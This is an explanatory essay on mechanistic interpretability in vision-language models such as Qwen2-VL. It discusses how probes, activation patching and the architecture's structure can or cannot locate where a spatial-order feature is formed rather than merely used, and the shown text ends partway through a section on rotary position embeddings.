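# Locating where a feature is formed in a multimodal model, and what its downstream use can show

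## What it means for a feature to be formed at a place in the model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text and produces more text. In most of these models, one network turns the picture into vectors and passes them to a language model, which predicts words. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the order of the objects in a picture. Researchers often find a feature at the point where the model uses it to answer a question. This doesn't show where the feature was formed, because dozens of layers lie between the pixels and that point.

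Suppose a model is shown a row of three squares, coloured red, green and blue from left to right, and has to complete the sentence "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" with "red". In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models on pictures of this kind. Most of their results concern Qwen2-VL-7B, an openly released model from Alibaba, which gets practically all of these questions right. To do this, the model must represent, somewhere, each square's position as well as its colour.

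### From pixels to answer

The picture first enters the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a grid of vectors. Qwen2-VL's encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide and gives each patch a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where attention mixes information from other patches into each one. For the three squares, the grid measures 24 by 24. A small network called the projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. According to *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the model's projector also merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector, reducing 576 patches to 144. Google's Gemma 3, another of the five models, also reduces the number of vectors. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors, which the model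 averages down to 256 before a single linear map converts them to the language model's input space.

The language backbone is the language model that receives the projected image vectors together with the text. The positions that hold image vectors are called visual tokens. In the running example they form a 12 by 12 grid, and each coloured square covers four of them. Every position has a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer updates. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on transformer internals, describes each layer as "reading" from this stream by a linear projection and "writing" its result back by addition. The model predicts the next word at the last position of the prompt, called the final token. This position starts with no information about the picture, so any visual information the answer requires has to move there from the visual tokens.

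Some models depart from this plan. Gemma 4 12B, one of the models in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), has no vision encoder and feeds pixel patches straight into the language model, so any visual feature must be formed in the language model, though one can still ask at which layer. Qwen3-VL has an encoder, but a mechanism called DeepStack injects vectors from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the backbone (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

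### Presence, use and origin

A feature is present at a site if an observer can decode it from the vectors there. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from those vectors. Cui and colleagues trained probes on the visual tokens of the squares, just after the projector, to distinguish left, middle and right positions. After training on 90 images, the probes were almost perfect on 30 new ones.

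Saying that the model uses a feature at a site is a stronger claim, because it means the output depends on the feature there. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, in which they replace an internal vector in one run (the clean run) with the vector from a run on another input (the counterfactual run). Suppose the clean answer is red, the first square, while the counterfactual run has a picture with other colours and a question whose answer is black, the third square. When Cui and colleagues replaced the final token's vector in this way, one layer at a time, the output changed to blue, the third square of the *clean* picture, in layers 20 to 22 of the backbone's 28. The transplanted vector therefore carried the answer's position in the row but not its colour. This is order information, a representation of which object is first, second or third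 along an axis, whatever the objects are.

A model may not use a feature everywhere that a probe can read it. The probes read the order from the squares' own visual tokens, but when the same researchers swapped only those tokens between runs, the model's answer did not reliably change.

A site is the origin of a feature if the computation there first produced it. The final token is a poor candidate because the order of the squares reaches it from elsewhere. It is a carrier, a site that holds or passes on a feature produced earlier. Cui and colleagues looked further upstream by training separate probes inside Qwen2-VL's encoder. Accuracy was 29.4% at layer 0, no better than guessing among three positions, then 91.3% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 10. In Gemma 3, whose encoder adds a position vector to each patch at the start, the same kind of probe scored 100% at layer 0. But the squares always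 stood in the same places, so a probe could reach that score by reading their coordinates, even if the model had not yet represented their order. The researchers needed a second layout of squares to distinguish coordinates from order. Even a clear rise in accuracy across layers would only show where the feature becomes easy to decode, not what a layer adds when it "produces" the feature.

### Why information alone cannot settle it

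One might try to define the origin as the place where information about the feature first appears. The attempt fails for a mathematical reason. Let Y be the label of interest, here the colour to the left of the green square, and let X₁ and X₂ be the complete states of an earlier and a later layer. If the model computes X₂ from X₁ alone, the data processing inequality holds:

I(Y; X₂) ≤ I(Y; X₁)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The inequality means that processing can lose bits but cannot add any, so all the information the model will ever have about the picture is already in the pixels.

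In the running case, we can compute the mutual information between the label and each layer. The pictures use six colours. With green in the middle, five remain for the left-hand square, and if they are equally frequent, the label contains log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. If the model always answers correctly, its prediction carries all of those bits. Every earlier layer must carry at least as much information about the label as the prediction does, and cannot carry more than the label contains. Mutual information is therefore the same from the input pixels to the last layer, with no step that could mark where the feature is formed.

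Alain and Bengio (2016) made the general point in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which introduced layer-by-layer linear probes. They compared a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) later proved the corresponding result for text in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They showed that the vectors a language model computes from a sentence cannot provide more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They concluded that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", at least until someone defines ease of extraction.

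The inequality has two limits that matter for locating features. First, it applies to a layer's complete state across all positions, not to any single position. Information at the final token rises from zero to enough for an answer because attention moves it there. Second, the inequality requires that the later layer depend only on the earlier one, a condition DeepStack breaks. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in the original design, the vectors injected later come from crops at twice the linear resolution of the first view. A backbone layer can then hold details of the picture that the previous layer never received. In both cases, information about a feature increases at a site that has computed nothing about it.

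### What layers create

Even if layers add no information, they can put existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio measured this by training linear probes on the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in a photograph. The probes' error rate was 99% on raw pixels and 31% after the last block, and it fell almost without interruption in between.

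Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a formula. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, in terms of log-probability, that any member of V achieves when it predicts Y from X; H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without any X to look at. Usable information is the difference:

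I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase usable information. The paper that introduced the measure gives the example of an encrypted message, which completely determines the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher until it is decrypted. That paper describes the measure as violating the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because no new information is created. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and does not apply to usable information, which is a different quantity.

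A predictor that has to learn from examples also gains from a better form, even if nothing in principle prevents it from using a worse one. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that approaches the best possible one as its training data grow. They showed that, for two classes drawn from high-dimensional Gaussian distributions and any finite amount of training data, some processing of the input before classification lowers the error.

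The origin of a feature is therefore relative to a reader, and researchers have disagreed about which reader to choose. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. They are right for their purpose, but a powerful enough probe would find the order of the squares in the raw pixels and place every origin there. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Their view is the better starting point for locating a feature's origin, because the readers that matter are the model's own later layers, which have fixed weights and cannot learn a new decoder. Since those layers begin by taking linear projections, a linear probe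 is a reasonable stand-in for them, though it may pick up a direction that no later layer reads.

### A working definition

A feature forms at a site, then, if

(a) it is available there, but not before, in the form that later layers read;

(b) the site's own computation wrote it and did not merely carry it;

(c) the model's normal output depends on that writing.

Condition (a) requires comparing layers, but comparing two probe scores can mislead, because a later layer may have gained one aspect of a property while losing another. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the earlier and later representations together and another on the earlier one alone, then subtract the second score from the first. In RoBERTa, a language model, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the deeper layers. With their correction, only the information already in the input word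 vectors had faded, while the information added by context persisted. They used the input layer as the earlier representation. Using the immediately preceding layer instead would come close to measuring what is "available here, but not before".

A rise in a probe's score may not be due to anything the model has learned. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier, with random weights, cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This is one reason probing studies need controls.

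Condition (b) is needed because a residual stream carries information forward by default. A vector written at layer 2 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless something cancels it. Attention also carries information between positions. It writes a new vector at the final token, but the content of that vector comes from the visual tokens. Neither kind of carrying counts as forming the feature. The case is harder when a later site reworks what it receives. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that goals stated in the text change the visual representations inside the model, and that these changes affect its answers. On the definition above, such a site forms a feature if later layers read the reworked version and could not have read the old one. Otherwise, it has only strengthened or weakened something that was already there.

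The word "normal" in condition (c) excludes computations that matter only after an experimenter has damaged the model. For example, when Cui and colleagues removed the order of the squares from the visual tokens, Qwen2-VL's backbone computed order information itself in its middle layers. This is a backup mechanism, meaning a computation that supplies a feature when its usual source is missing. The result shows that the backbone can compute order information, but not how much it does so when the picture is intact.

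The definition allows a feature to be formed in more than one place. Two parts of a model may each write the same feature, and the output may depend on both, but more on one than the other. Formation may also be gradual. The probe scores in Qwen2-VL's encoder rise over about ten layers, and if each of these layers contributes a little, the feature is formed across the whole range.

### Origin in a run and origin in training

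So far, "origin" has meant the place where a feature arises in one forward pass, the computation from picture to answer. A separate question is when and why the weights at that place came to produce the feature, and the answer can lie in a different part of the model.

Qwen2-VL's encoder, for example, began as a vision network that others had already trained, though with a new scheme for encoding position. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder alone, then trained all parts together, then froze the encoder while they tuned the language model on instructions. At every stage, they scored the model only on its text predictions. So even if the encoder forms the order of the squares in every run, it may do so because the language model's errors shaped it during training. That can't be the reason in Gemma 3. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes that Gemma 3's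 encoder stays frozen while the language model trains, so the encoder must have learned beforehand whatever it computes. Knowing the training schedule narrows down the possible causes, but only comparing checkpoints from training could show when a feature appeared.

### What depends on the answer

The practical reason to find where a feature is formed is to correct the model's failures. Qwen2-VL-7B answers almost every question about coloured squares correctly, but only 73% of those about composite photographs of three real objects. Cui and colleagues argue that understanding and correcting such failures requires knowing where order information comes from. They conclude from their findings that developers should put more effort into training vision encoders.

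That advice depends on the claim about origin being correct. If the encoder forms a weak or wrong order on photographs, then tuning the language model with the encoder frozen, as in the last stage of Qwen2-VL's training, does not fix the encoder. The backbone might learn to compensate, since the pixels still determine the order, but it would have to learn a computation that the encoder was supposed to perform. If the encoder's order is sound and the backbone misreads it, retraining the encoder targets the wrong network. The two faults can look identical at the final token, because in both cases the vector there points to the wrong square.

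## What finding a feature in use shows, and what it leaves open

Researchers found spatial features in use inside vision-language models before they asked where those features come from. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B keeps the properties of one object apart from those of another. They showed the model several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that described all but one of them. For a picture of a red square and a blue circle with the caption "This is an image with a red square and a", the correct continuation is "blue circle".

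### Position first, then colour and shape

Using pictures of six objects in two rows of three, the researchers first applied principal component analysis to the final token's vectors. This method finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Around layers 19 and 20, the vectors grouped by where the missing object was, whatever it looked like. In layers 23 to 27, they grouped by its colour and shape. This suggests that the model works out where the missing object is and then uses that location to look up its appearance.

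Such groups show that a feature is present. To test for use, Assouel and colleagues turned to attention heads, the units within a layer that each copy information from some positions to another. They took two pictures that differed in one respect, moved a single head's output at the final token from one run to the other, and measured how far the model's preference shifted:

s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a])

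M(c)[a] is the raw score the model gives the word a in the clean run c, and c\* is the same run with the transplanted output. The word a is the clean answer, and a\* is the answer expected if the head does what the researchers suppose. A head that plays no part in producing the answer scores zero.

The mediation analysis used pictures of two objects, with 50 samples for each of two conditions. In the first condition, the two pictures showed the same objects with their positions swapped. Suppose the clean picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption has already mentioned the red square, so the blue circle is the missing object. In the other picture, the blue circle is on the left. Transplanting a head that carries the missing object's position would bring "left" into the clean run, so the model should say "red" again, because the red square is on the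 left there. The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In the second condition, the positions stayed the same but the missing object looked different, so the transplant should make the model name the new colour. The heads with that effect were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

Assouel and colleagues also altered the visual tokens' keys. An attention head compares a query from the current position with the key at each position it can read from, and copies most from the positions whose keys match best. If the later heads find an object by its place, the keys should contain a position code, a vector that represents a place regardless of which object is there. They estimated this code by averaging the difference between the keys at two places over many pictures. From layer 21 to the end of the backbone, they added this average difference to one object's keys and subtracted it from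 the other's. When asked for the colour of one of the shapes, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places.

This is strong evidence of use, because the edit contained no information about what the objects in that picture looked like. It doesn't show where the position code was formed, since the code was already in the visual tokens when the researchers changed it. The exchange worked far less well in the layers before 21, but the code may still be present there without heads using it to look up colours. A similar edit to the values, the vectors that heads copy, did have a significant effect in layers 5 to 15.

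### How the account changed in 2026

The conference version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), extends the work from one model to seven and adds an earlier stage. When the caption mentions a red square, heads in layers 12 to 16 of Qwen2-VL copy the square's position code from its visual tokens to the words that describe the square. Heads in layers 18 and 19 then select the position of the object still to be described, and heads in layers 20 to 27 retrieve its features. The mediation analysis still uses 50 samples per condition. The paper replaces the earlier figure of 93% to 99% with a chart of the key exchange results for six models, and describes the exchange as highly effective in all of them. On photorealistic pictures of two coloured animals, edits to the position codes worked in more than 79% of cases for every stage and model, although this figure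 comes from the best settings in a sweep.

The earliest stage that mediation analysis found in Qwen2-VL moved from layer 18 to layer 12 because the researchers examined other tokens. A search that works backward from the answer can keep finding earlier sites in this way, and a site where the model uses a feature looks much the same whether or not an earlier site exists.

In the 2026 version, the researchers also tested whether the code represents an object's place in the picture or its place among the other objects. They placed four objects in a two-by-two block and moved the block around a three-by-three grid so that one object always stood in the centre cell. That object was at the lower right of the block in one arrangement and at the upper left in another. In the Qwen models, the final token's vector followed the object's place within the block more closely than its place in the picture.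 The difference was smaller in LLaVA, another family of open models. This suggests that Qwen's final token holds something close to order rather than coordinates, but the test doesn't show which layer converted coordinates into order.

Assouel and colleagues argue that the heads retrieve position codes that the visual tokens already hold. The researchers discuss a possible link with the model's built-in position embeddings, but they don't claim to have found the origin of the codes. They also leave open whether the architecture or the training data gave rise to the mechanism.

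### Position at the word for an object

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced spatial information through the text. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same question, such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the cat. At a given layer, they replaced some of the vectors in the original run with those from the mirrored run. Replacing the vectors for the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while replacing those for all the text tokens had an increasing effect in later layers. Replacing only the vectors for the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers.

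The early effect of the visual tokens is weak evidence about where the representation of order is formed. At the start of the backbone, those tokens hold everything the model has received about the picture, so replacing all of them must change the answer, whether they contain a finished representation of order or something much cruder.

The result for object words is more informative, and Kang and colleagues went on to isolate the spatial information at these words. They placed objects at each point of a four-by-four grid and recorded the vector at the object's word. From each vector they subtracted that object's average over all the places. For each place, they then averaged the remainders over many objects to get what they call a spatial ID. On photographs with left-right questions, they added the spatial ID of a wrong place and subtracted that of its mirror position. Across 11 models,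 this reversed the preference between left and right in a median of just under 65% of cases. Noise vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%, so some of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model, but the gap is large enough to show that the answers depend on spatial information at these words.

Unlike Assouel and colleagues, they also sketch an origin. If a head at the object's word attends mainly to the object's own patch, and the patch's vector is a sum of content, position and a little noise, then averaging removes the content and leaves

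Δ(p) ≈ M(ψ(p) − ψ̄)

Here Δ(p) is the spatial ID for place p, ψ(p) is the model's encoding of that place, ψ̄ is the average encoding over the grid, and M is a fixed matrix. The object's word would then carry a position that came from the patch. The derivation leaves open whether the vision encoder or the backbone put the position there. Kang and colleagues found that a simple linear fit from position encodings to spatial IDs explained most of the variance. But the encodings and the IDs both vary with place on the same grid, so a good fit is likely wherever the IDs came from. Kang and colleagues describe the derivation as highly minimal and allow that the real circuit may be more distributed and nonlinear.

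### The final-token exchange, layer by layer

Cui and colleagues observe that these two lines of work show that models use order information, but not where it comes from. Their study opens with the same type of experiment. It is an exchange at the final token between a clean run, whose answer is red (the first square), and a counterfactual run, whose answer is black (the third).

Each exchange replaces the final token's vector at one layer and leaves the vectors at all other positions, including the visual tokens, unchanged. The remaining layers then compute an answer from this mixture. The researchers repeat this for each layer and average the probability of each possible answer over 100 pairs of runs, using only pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly without any exchange.

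The output stays red for exchanges at layers 0 to 19. Whatever the final token holds at those layers, the later layers either don't use it or overwrite it with information from the clean run's other positions. An exchange that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the vector contains no information about order.

For layers 20 to 22, the output is blue, the colour of the third square in the clean picture, so the transplanted vector carries a position but no colour. The squares were always in the same three places, so this position could be "third in the row" or "on the right of the picture". The grid test by Assouel and colleagues supports "third in the row" for the Qwen models.

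For layers 23 to 27, the output is black. By then the final token has retrieved the colour, so the transplant carries it into the clean run whatever the clean picture shows.

The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on a position held at the final token, separately from colour, before the colour arrives. Some computation must have produced that position by layer 20, but this could have happened anywhere in the vision encoder, the projector or the first 20 layers of the backbone.

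### Two models that the exchange cannot tell apart

Two invented models show the exact difference between using a feature and forming it. Both receive the row of three squares on a grid 12 columns wide, with the squares starting in columns 2, 6 and 10.

In model A, the vision encoder writes each square's colour and rank (1, 2 or 3) into the square's visual tokens. In model B, the encoder writes the colour and only the column number. Layer 10 of B's language backbone then compares the columns and adds the rank:

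rank(i) = 1 + the number of squares j with column(j) < column(i)

A rank and a column number are different features, because moving all three squares one column to the right changes every column number but no rank. Order information is therefore formed in the encoder in A and at layer 10 of the backbone in B.

After layer 10 the two models work in the same way. At layer 20, the final token receives the queried rank, which is one less than green's rank if the question asks for the square to its left and one more if it asks for the square to its right. At layer 23, it reads the colour of the square with that rank. Cui and colleagues' exchange gives these results:

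| Layer of the exchange | Squares' visual tokens in A | Squares' visual tokens in B | What the transplanted vector holds about the picture | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | colour, rank | colour, column | nothing | red |
| 10–19 | colour, rank | colour, column, rank | nothing | red |
| 20–22 | colour, rank | colour, column, rank | rank 3 | blue |
| 23–27 | colour, rank | colour, column, rank | rank 3, black | black |

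The outputs agree in every row, and they would agree for any other intervention on the final token. Suppose an experimenter replaces the final token's vector at some layer with an arbitrary vector v, which might come from another run, consist of zeros or noise, or be chosen to push the answer in some direction. In these language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the replacement doesn't affect the visual tokens, which come before it. The final token takes information from the visual tokens only at layers 20 and 23, when they hold the same ranks and colours in both models. Every computation after the replacement therefore has the same inputs in A as in B and gives the same output.

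The same argument applies to swapping a single head's output at the final token and to making replacements at several layers at once. A probe on the final token couldn't distinguish A from B either, because its training data would be identical for both. More picture pairs or a 100% success rate would strengthen the evidence that the feature is used, but wouldn't favour either model.

The same argument applies to most of the experiments by Assouel and colleagues. Whether the caption's words retrieve the rank at layer 12 or later heads use it in their keys at layer 21, the rank is the same in models A and B. The models differ in what the squares' visual tokens hold before layer 10, so a test of origin has to examine those earlier layers, for instance with exchanges on the visual tokens themselves. The problem also arises in real models. Cui and colleagues found the same three phases at the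 final token in all five of their models, although their other experiments suggest different origins.

### Why repairing an error does not locate its cause

The same ambiguity affects explanations of a model's mistakes. Models make more errors in the caption task when the objects share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues averaged the output of the position-selecting heads on easier pictures and inserted the result while the model processed the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.1%, closing half of the gap to its 91.2% on the easier pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32.1%, closing about a tenth of the gap to its 70.3%. Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of the position codes cause binding errors, and the experiment supports this for part of the errors. But a wrong rank at the final token can come from either the encoder or the backbone,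 and inserting a correct rank at layer 20 repairs the answer in both cases.

Kang and colleagues tried to identify the faulty component in two other models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. When these models answered wrongly, the spatial IDs at the object words tended to be wrong too, which is a good reason to look for the fault before the stage that reasons over the words. To look further upstream, the researchers blurred either the object in question or other parts of the photograph. In LLaVA, wrong answers were associated with relatively greater sensitivity to blurring outside the object, so the researchers attributed these failures to the vision encoder. They found no such difference in Llama and attributed its failures to the transfer from image to text.

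The conclusion about LLaVA's encoder goes beyond the evidence, because blurring pixels changes the input to every later component. If the encoder represented all the objects well and the backbone attended to the wrong patches, blurring those patches would also change the answer. Kang and colleagues call their diagnosis preliminary and suggest using it to choose which part of a model to fine-tune when resources are scarce.

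### Processing stages named from final-token probes

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) used linear probes at the final token to divide the backbone into stages. They showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the dog's breed, then kept the probes fixed and changed the question. Replacing "image" with "picture" tests sensitivity to wording. Replacing "animal" with "plane" changes both the concept and the correct answer, while asking for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no changes only the form of the answer.

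The layers at which each change lowered the probes' accuracy suggest four stages: visual grounding in layers 1 to 4, integration of the question's wording in layers 5 to 11, semantic reasoning in layers 12 to 15, and answer formatting from layer 16. Qwen2-VL showed the same sequence at different depths, with a longer reasoning stage from about layer 10 to layer 20.

The study shows that breed can be decoded from the final token's vector and that the prompt's effect on this vector changes regularly with depth. This pattern is consistent across models, so the stages are a useful description. But the study includes no intervention, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the breed, and the model doesn't need the breed to answer whether the picture shows an animal. A fall in probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. Because the probes stay fixed, their accuracy drops if the new wording moves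 the vectors, even if a new probe could still decode the breed.

By "visual grounding", Yu and Lee mean that the first four layers bring visual information into the final token before the wording of the question has much influence. The term doesn't imply that these layers work out what is in the picture. All their probes are in the language backbone, so the encoder could already have distinguished the breeds. If breed information reaches the final token within the first few layers, the backbone has had few layers in which to compute it, which is weak evidence that the encoder did so. Yu and Lee make no claim about this. They note that a different design or a different way of training the encoder could shift or blur the stages.

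### The attention heads behind object localisation

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, make a claim about origin, but their map of attention heads isn't the evidence for it. To make the map, they asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 for the coordinates of a box around a named object. They also made a second version of 50 photographs, with the object removed and the background filled in. They then copied one head's outputs at the prompt's tokens from the original run into the run without the object, and measured how much of the lost ability to predict the correct box came back. Only a few heads had a large effect, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL.

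They then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effect. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of low-importance heads, so the models do rely on the high-importance ones. However, the photographs in each pair differ in whether the object is present, so a head can score well by carrying information about the object's presence as well as its location. The map also doesn't distinguish heads that read a position the encoder supplied from heads that read one the backbone computed a few layers earlier.

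Schaumlöffel and colleagues claim that the language model backbone reconstructs positional information rather than relying on what the encoder supplies. They trained separate probes throughout the encoder, the projector and the backbone to predict each visual token's position in the grid. The probes could predict position from the encoder's early layers but largely failed by its last ones. In the backbone, their accuracy started low and peaked at layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA model and at layer 7 in InternVL. Comparing sites before and after the backbone begins provides evidence about origin that the heads can't.

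Another of their experiments supports the claim more directly, although they ran it to study how the models use an object's outline. They shuffled all the visual tokens at the backbone's input. The localisation score fell from 35.3% to 1.9% in the smaller LLaVA and from 72.6% to 4.7% in InternVL, while the models could still name the objects about as well as before. If the backbone relied mainly on position information that the encoder had put in each token, the shuffle should have done much less harm. These models evidently depend on the order of the tokens, which the backbone has to turn into positions in the image. But the shuffle makes token order conflict with any position information from the encoder, so it shows which of the two has more effect when they disagree. The other may still contribute when they agree. A token's position is also a different feature from the order of the squares.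 A backbone that works out each token's position has the equivalent of model B's column numbers, and it would still have to compare them to obtain a rank.

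## Which places the architecture rules out

A model's wiring settles some questions about origin before anyone runs an experiment. A site computes its vectors from the inputs that reach it and from nothing else. Let u(x) stand for everything that reaches a site when the model processes input x, and h(x) for the site's resulting state. Then for any two inputs x and x′:

if u(x) = u(x′), then h(x) = h(x′)

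If the architecture makes a site's vectors identical for inputs x and x′, a feature that differs between those inputs can't be present at that site, so it can't originate there. Unlike a conclusion drawn from a failed probe, this one doesn't depend on the choice of decoder, because no decoder can distinguish identical vectors.

A similar argument rules out the projector as the place where the order of the squares is formed. Qwen2-VL's projector handles each two-by-two block of patches separately, so when it processes a block from the green square, the only information it has about the red square is what the encoder has already mixed in. The projector can change the form of a comparison that the encoder has made, but only the attention layers of the encoder or the backbone can compare the squares.

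### Features that depend on the question

Suppose someone shows Qwen2-VL the same row of squares twice, asking first for the colour to the left of the green square and then for the colour to its right. The vision encoder receives only the picture, so it produces the same vectors both times and can't represent which square the question is about.

Causal attention, the backbone's rule that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, extends this exclusion. If the picture comes before the question, the question cannot change the visual tokens at any layer. Text before the picture can affect them, but it is often the same in every run. Cui and colleagues, for example, always used a system prompt that told the model to respond in one token and contained no information about left or right.

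For example, in "Is the cup left of the plate?", the cup is the target, the object whose position is being asked about, and the plate is the reference. "Is the plate left of the cup?" swaps the roles and reverses the answer, while the picture stays the same. When the picture comes before the question, no visual token at any layer can represent which object is the target.

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) ran activation patching on both kinds of change in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral. When two objects had swapped places in the picture, copying all the visual tokens from one run to the other almost always restored the first run's answer, at least in the earlier layers. When only the roles had changed, copying them restored almost nothing, as the researchers expected, because the copied vectors were the same as those they replaced. This result confirms that the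 patching code works, but it isn't independent evidence about where the model represents roles.

The architecture rules out the visual tokens, but experiments were needed to find a site that matters among the question's text tokens. The researchers took the vector at an object's name when the object was the target, subtracted the vector at the same name when it was the reference, and averaged the differences over many objects and two word orders. Shifting the two names' vectors against this direction weakened the preference for the correct answer more than shifting them the same distance in random directions, mostly in early to middle layers. Shifting them along it helped on real photographs. In LLaVA-1.6, the share of role-reversed pairs with both answers correct rose from 70.6% to 73.9%.

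The same reasoning applies within a question. "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the cup right of the plate?" are identical up to and including the word "cup", so the vector at that word can't encode which direction the question asks about. Likewise, when Song and colleagues or Kang and colleagues find spatial information at the first object's name, it can include that object's position in the image but not which object the question will compare it with.

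The encoder could form the rank of each coloured square, because that doesn't depend on the question. The rank of the square that the question asks about does depend on the question, and this is the feature Cui and colleagues moved between runs at the final token. When the picture comes first, causal attention means the model must form this feature at the text positions of the backbone, even if the encoder has already ranked every square. A claim that order information originates in the encoder can therefore only concern the ranks of the squares, not the choice among them.

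### When the question comes first

If the question comes before the picture, the representations of the visual tokens can depend on it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* examines the effect of this order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The researchers used pictures of coloured shapes, with each shape covering a four-by-four block of visual tokens, and placed one of three kinds of question before the picture. The model had to count the shapes with a given attribute, say whether any shape had it, or name the shape in a given direction from another. The referents of a question are the objects that fit it.

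They first trained linear probes on each object's visual tokens to predict whether the object was a referent. For spatial questions, accuracy began near chance (50%) and peaked in middle to late layers. It stayed at chance in every layer when the text before the picture was empty or only described objects. The visual tokens can't indicate the referent without the question, so these controls mainly show that the probes weren't relying on a regularity in the pictures, such as referents tending to appear in one place.

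To test for use, the researchers ran each picture with two prompts that differed in which object was the referent, and averaged the resulting differences in the objects' vectors. They added this average to an object's visual tokens or subtracted it. With one green shape in the picture, for example, adding the average to a shape of another colour should make the model count two green shapes. They tested 1,000 questions of each kind that the model had answered correctly. The edits changed the answer as intended in about 60% of the counting cases and in nearly all the other cases. Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. The averaged vectors also worked on natural photographs and mostly transferred between kinds of question, though those from spatial questions didn't transfer to counting.

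This is good evidence that the model marks referents in its visual tokens and uses the marks. It doesn't show which layer the marks form in, because each edit covered a block of 15 consecutive layers, chosen for its success on a validation set.

The question also changed how strongly the visual tokens represented colour and shape. The researchers estimated a direction for each colour and shape from pictures without text, then measured how far an object's vectors extended along it. A prompt to focus on shape strengthened the representation of the object's shape more than that of its colour, and a prompt to focus on colour did the reverse. With spatial questions, the representation of the referent's colour and shape grew stronger in late layers, several layers after probes could identify the referent.

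Freezing the referent's visual tokens made the model favour the correct colour or shape less strongly, whichever layer the freezing started at. But freezing blocks every later update to those tokens, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the loss came from the change in colour or shape. In a separate test, adding a colour or shape direction at the referent changed the model's confidence far more than adding it at another object.

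A referent mark requires both the question and the contents of the picture. The backbone computes it, but calling the backbone its origin would hide the difference from a feature that the backbone computes from the picture alone. Cui and colleagues list three possible origins for order information: the encoder, the language backbone, and an interaction between the two. A referent mark fits the third. The ranks of the squares don't require such an interaction, though a question placed before the picture could still strengthen them or prompt the backbone to compute them. If the picture comes first, the question can't have either effect at the visual tokens. The same weights can therefore form a feature at different sites depending on whether the picture or the question comes first, and a finding about origin holds only for the order that the experiment used.

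### How position enters the encoder

Attention by itself does not encode position. If an encoder had no other source of positional information, shuffling its input patches would shuffle its output vectors in the same way but leave their values unchanged. Designers therefore have to supply position separately, and how they do so determines the earliest layer that can represent it.

Gemma 3's encoder, a SigLIP model, adds a learned vector for each place to the patches at the input. If E is the linear map that turns the pixels xᵢ of patch i into a vector, and pᵢ is the learned vector for its place, the encoder starts from

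hᵢ = E xᵢ + pᵢ

The position is there before any attention takes place.

According to Wang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL's encoder drops such vectors in favour of two-dimensional rotary embeddings. The encoder starts from hᵢ = E xᵢ alone, so two patches with the same pixels begin with the same vector wherever they are. Position enters inside attention, where the encoder rotates each patch's query and key by angles proportional to the patch's coordinates. As *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) explains, half of the dimensions encode the horizontal coordinate and half the vertical one. For a query q at place m and a key k at place n, with R(m) as the rotation for place m, the match between them is

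(R(m) q)ᵀ (R(n) k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k

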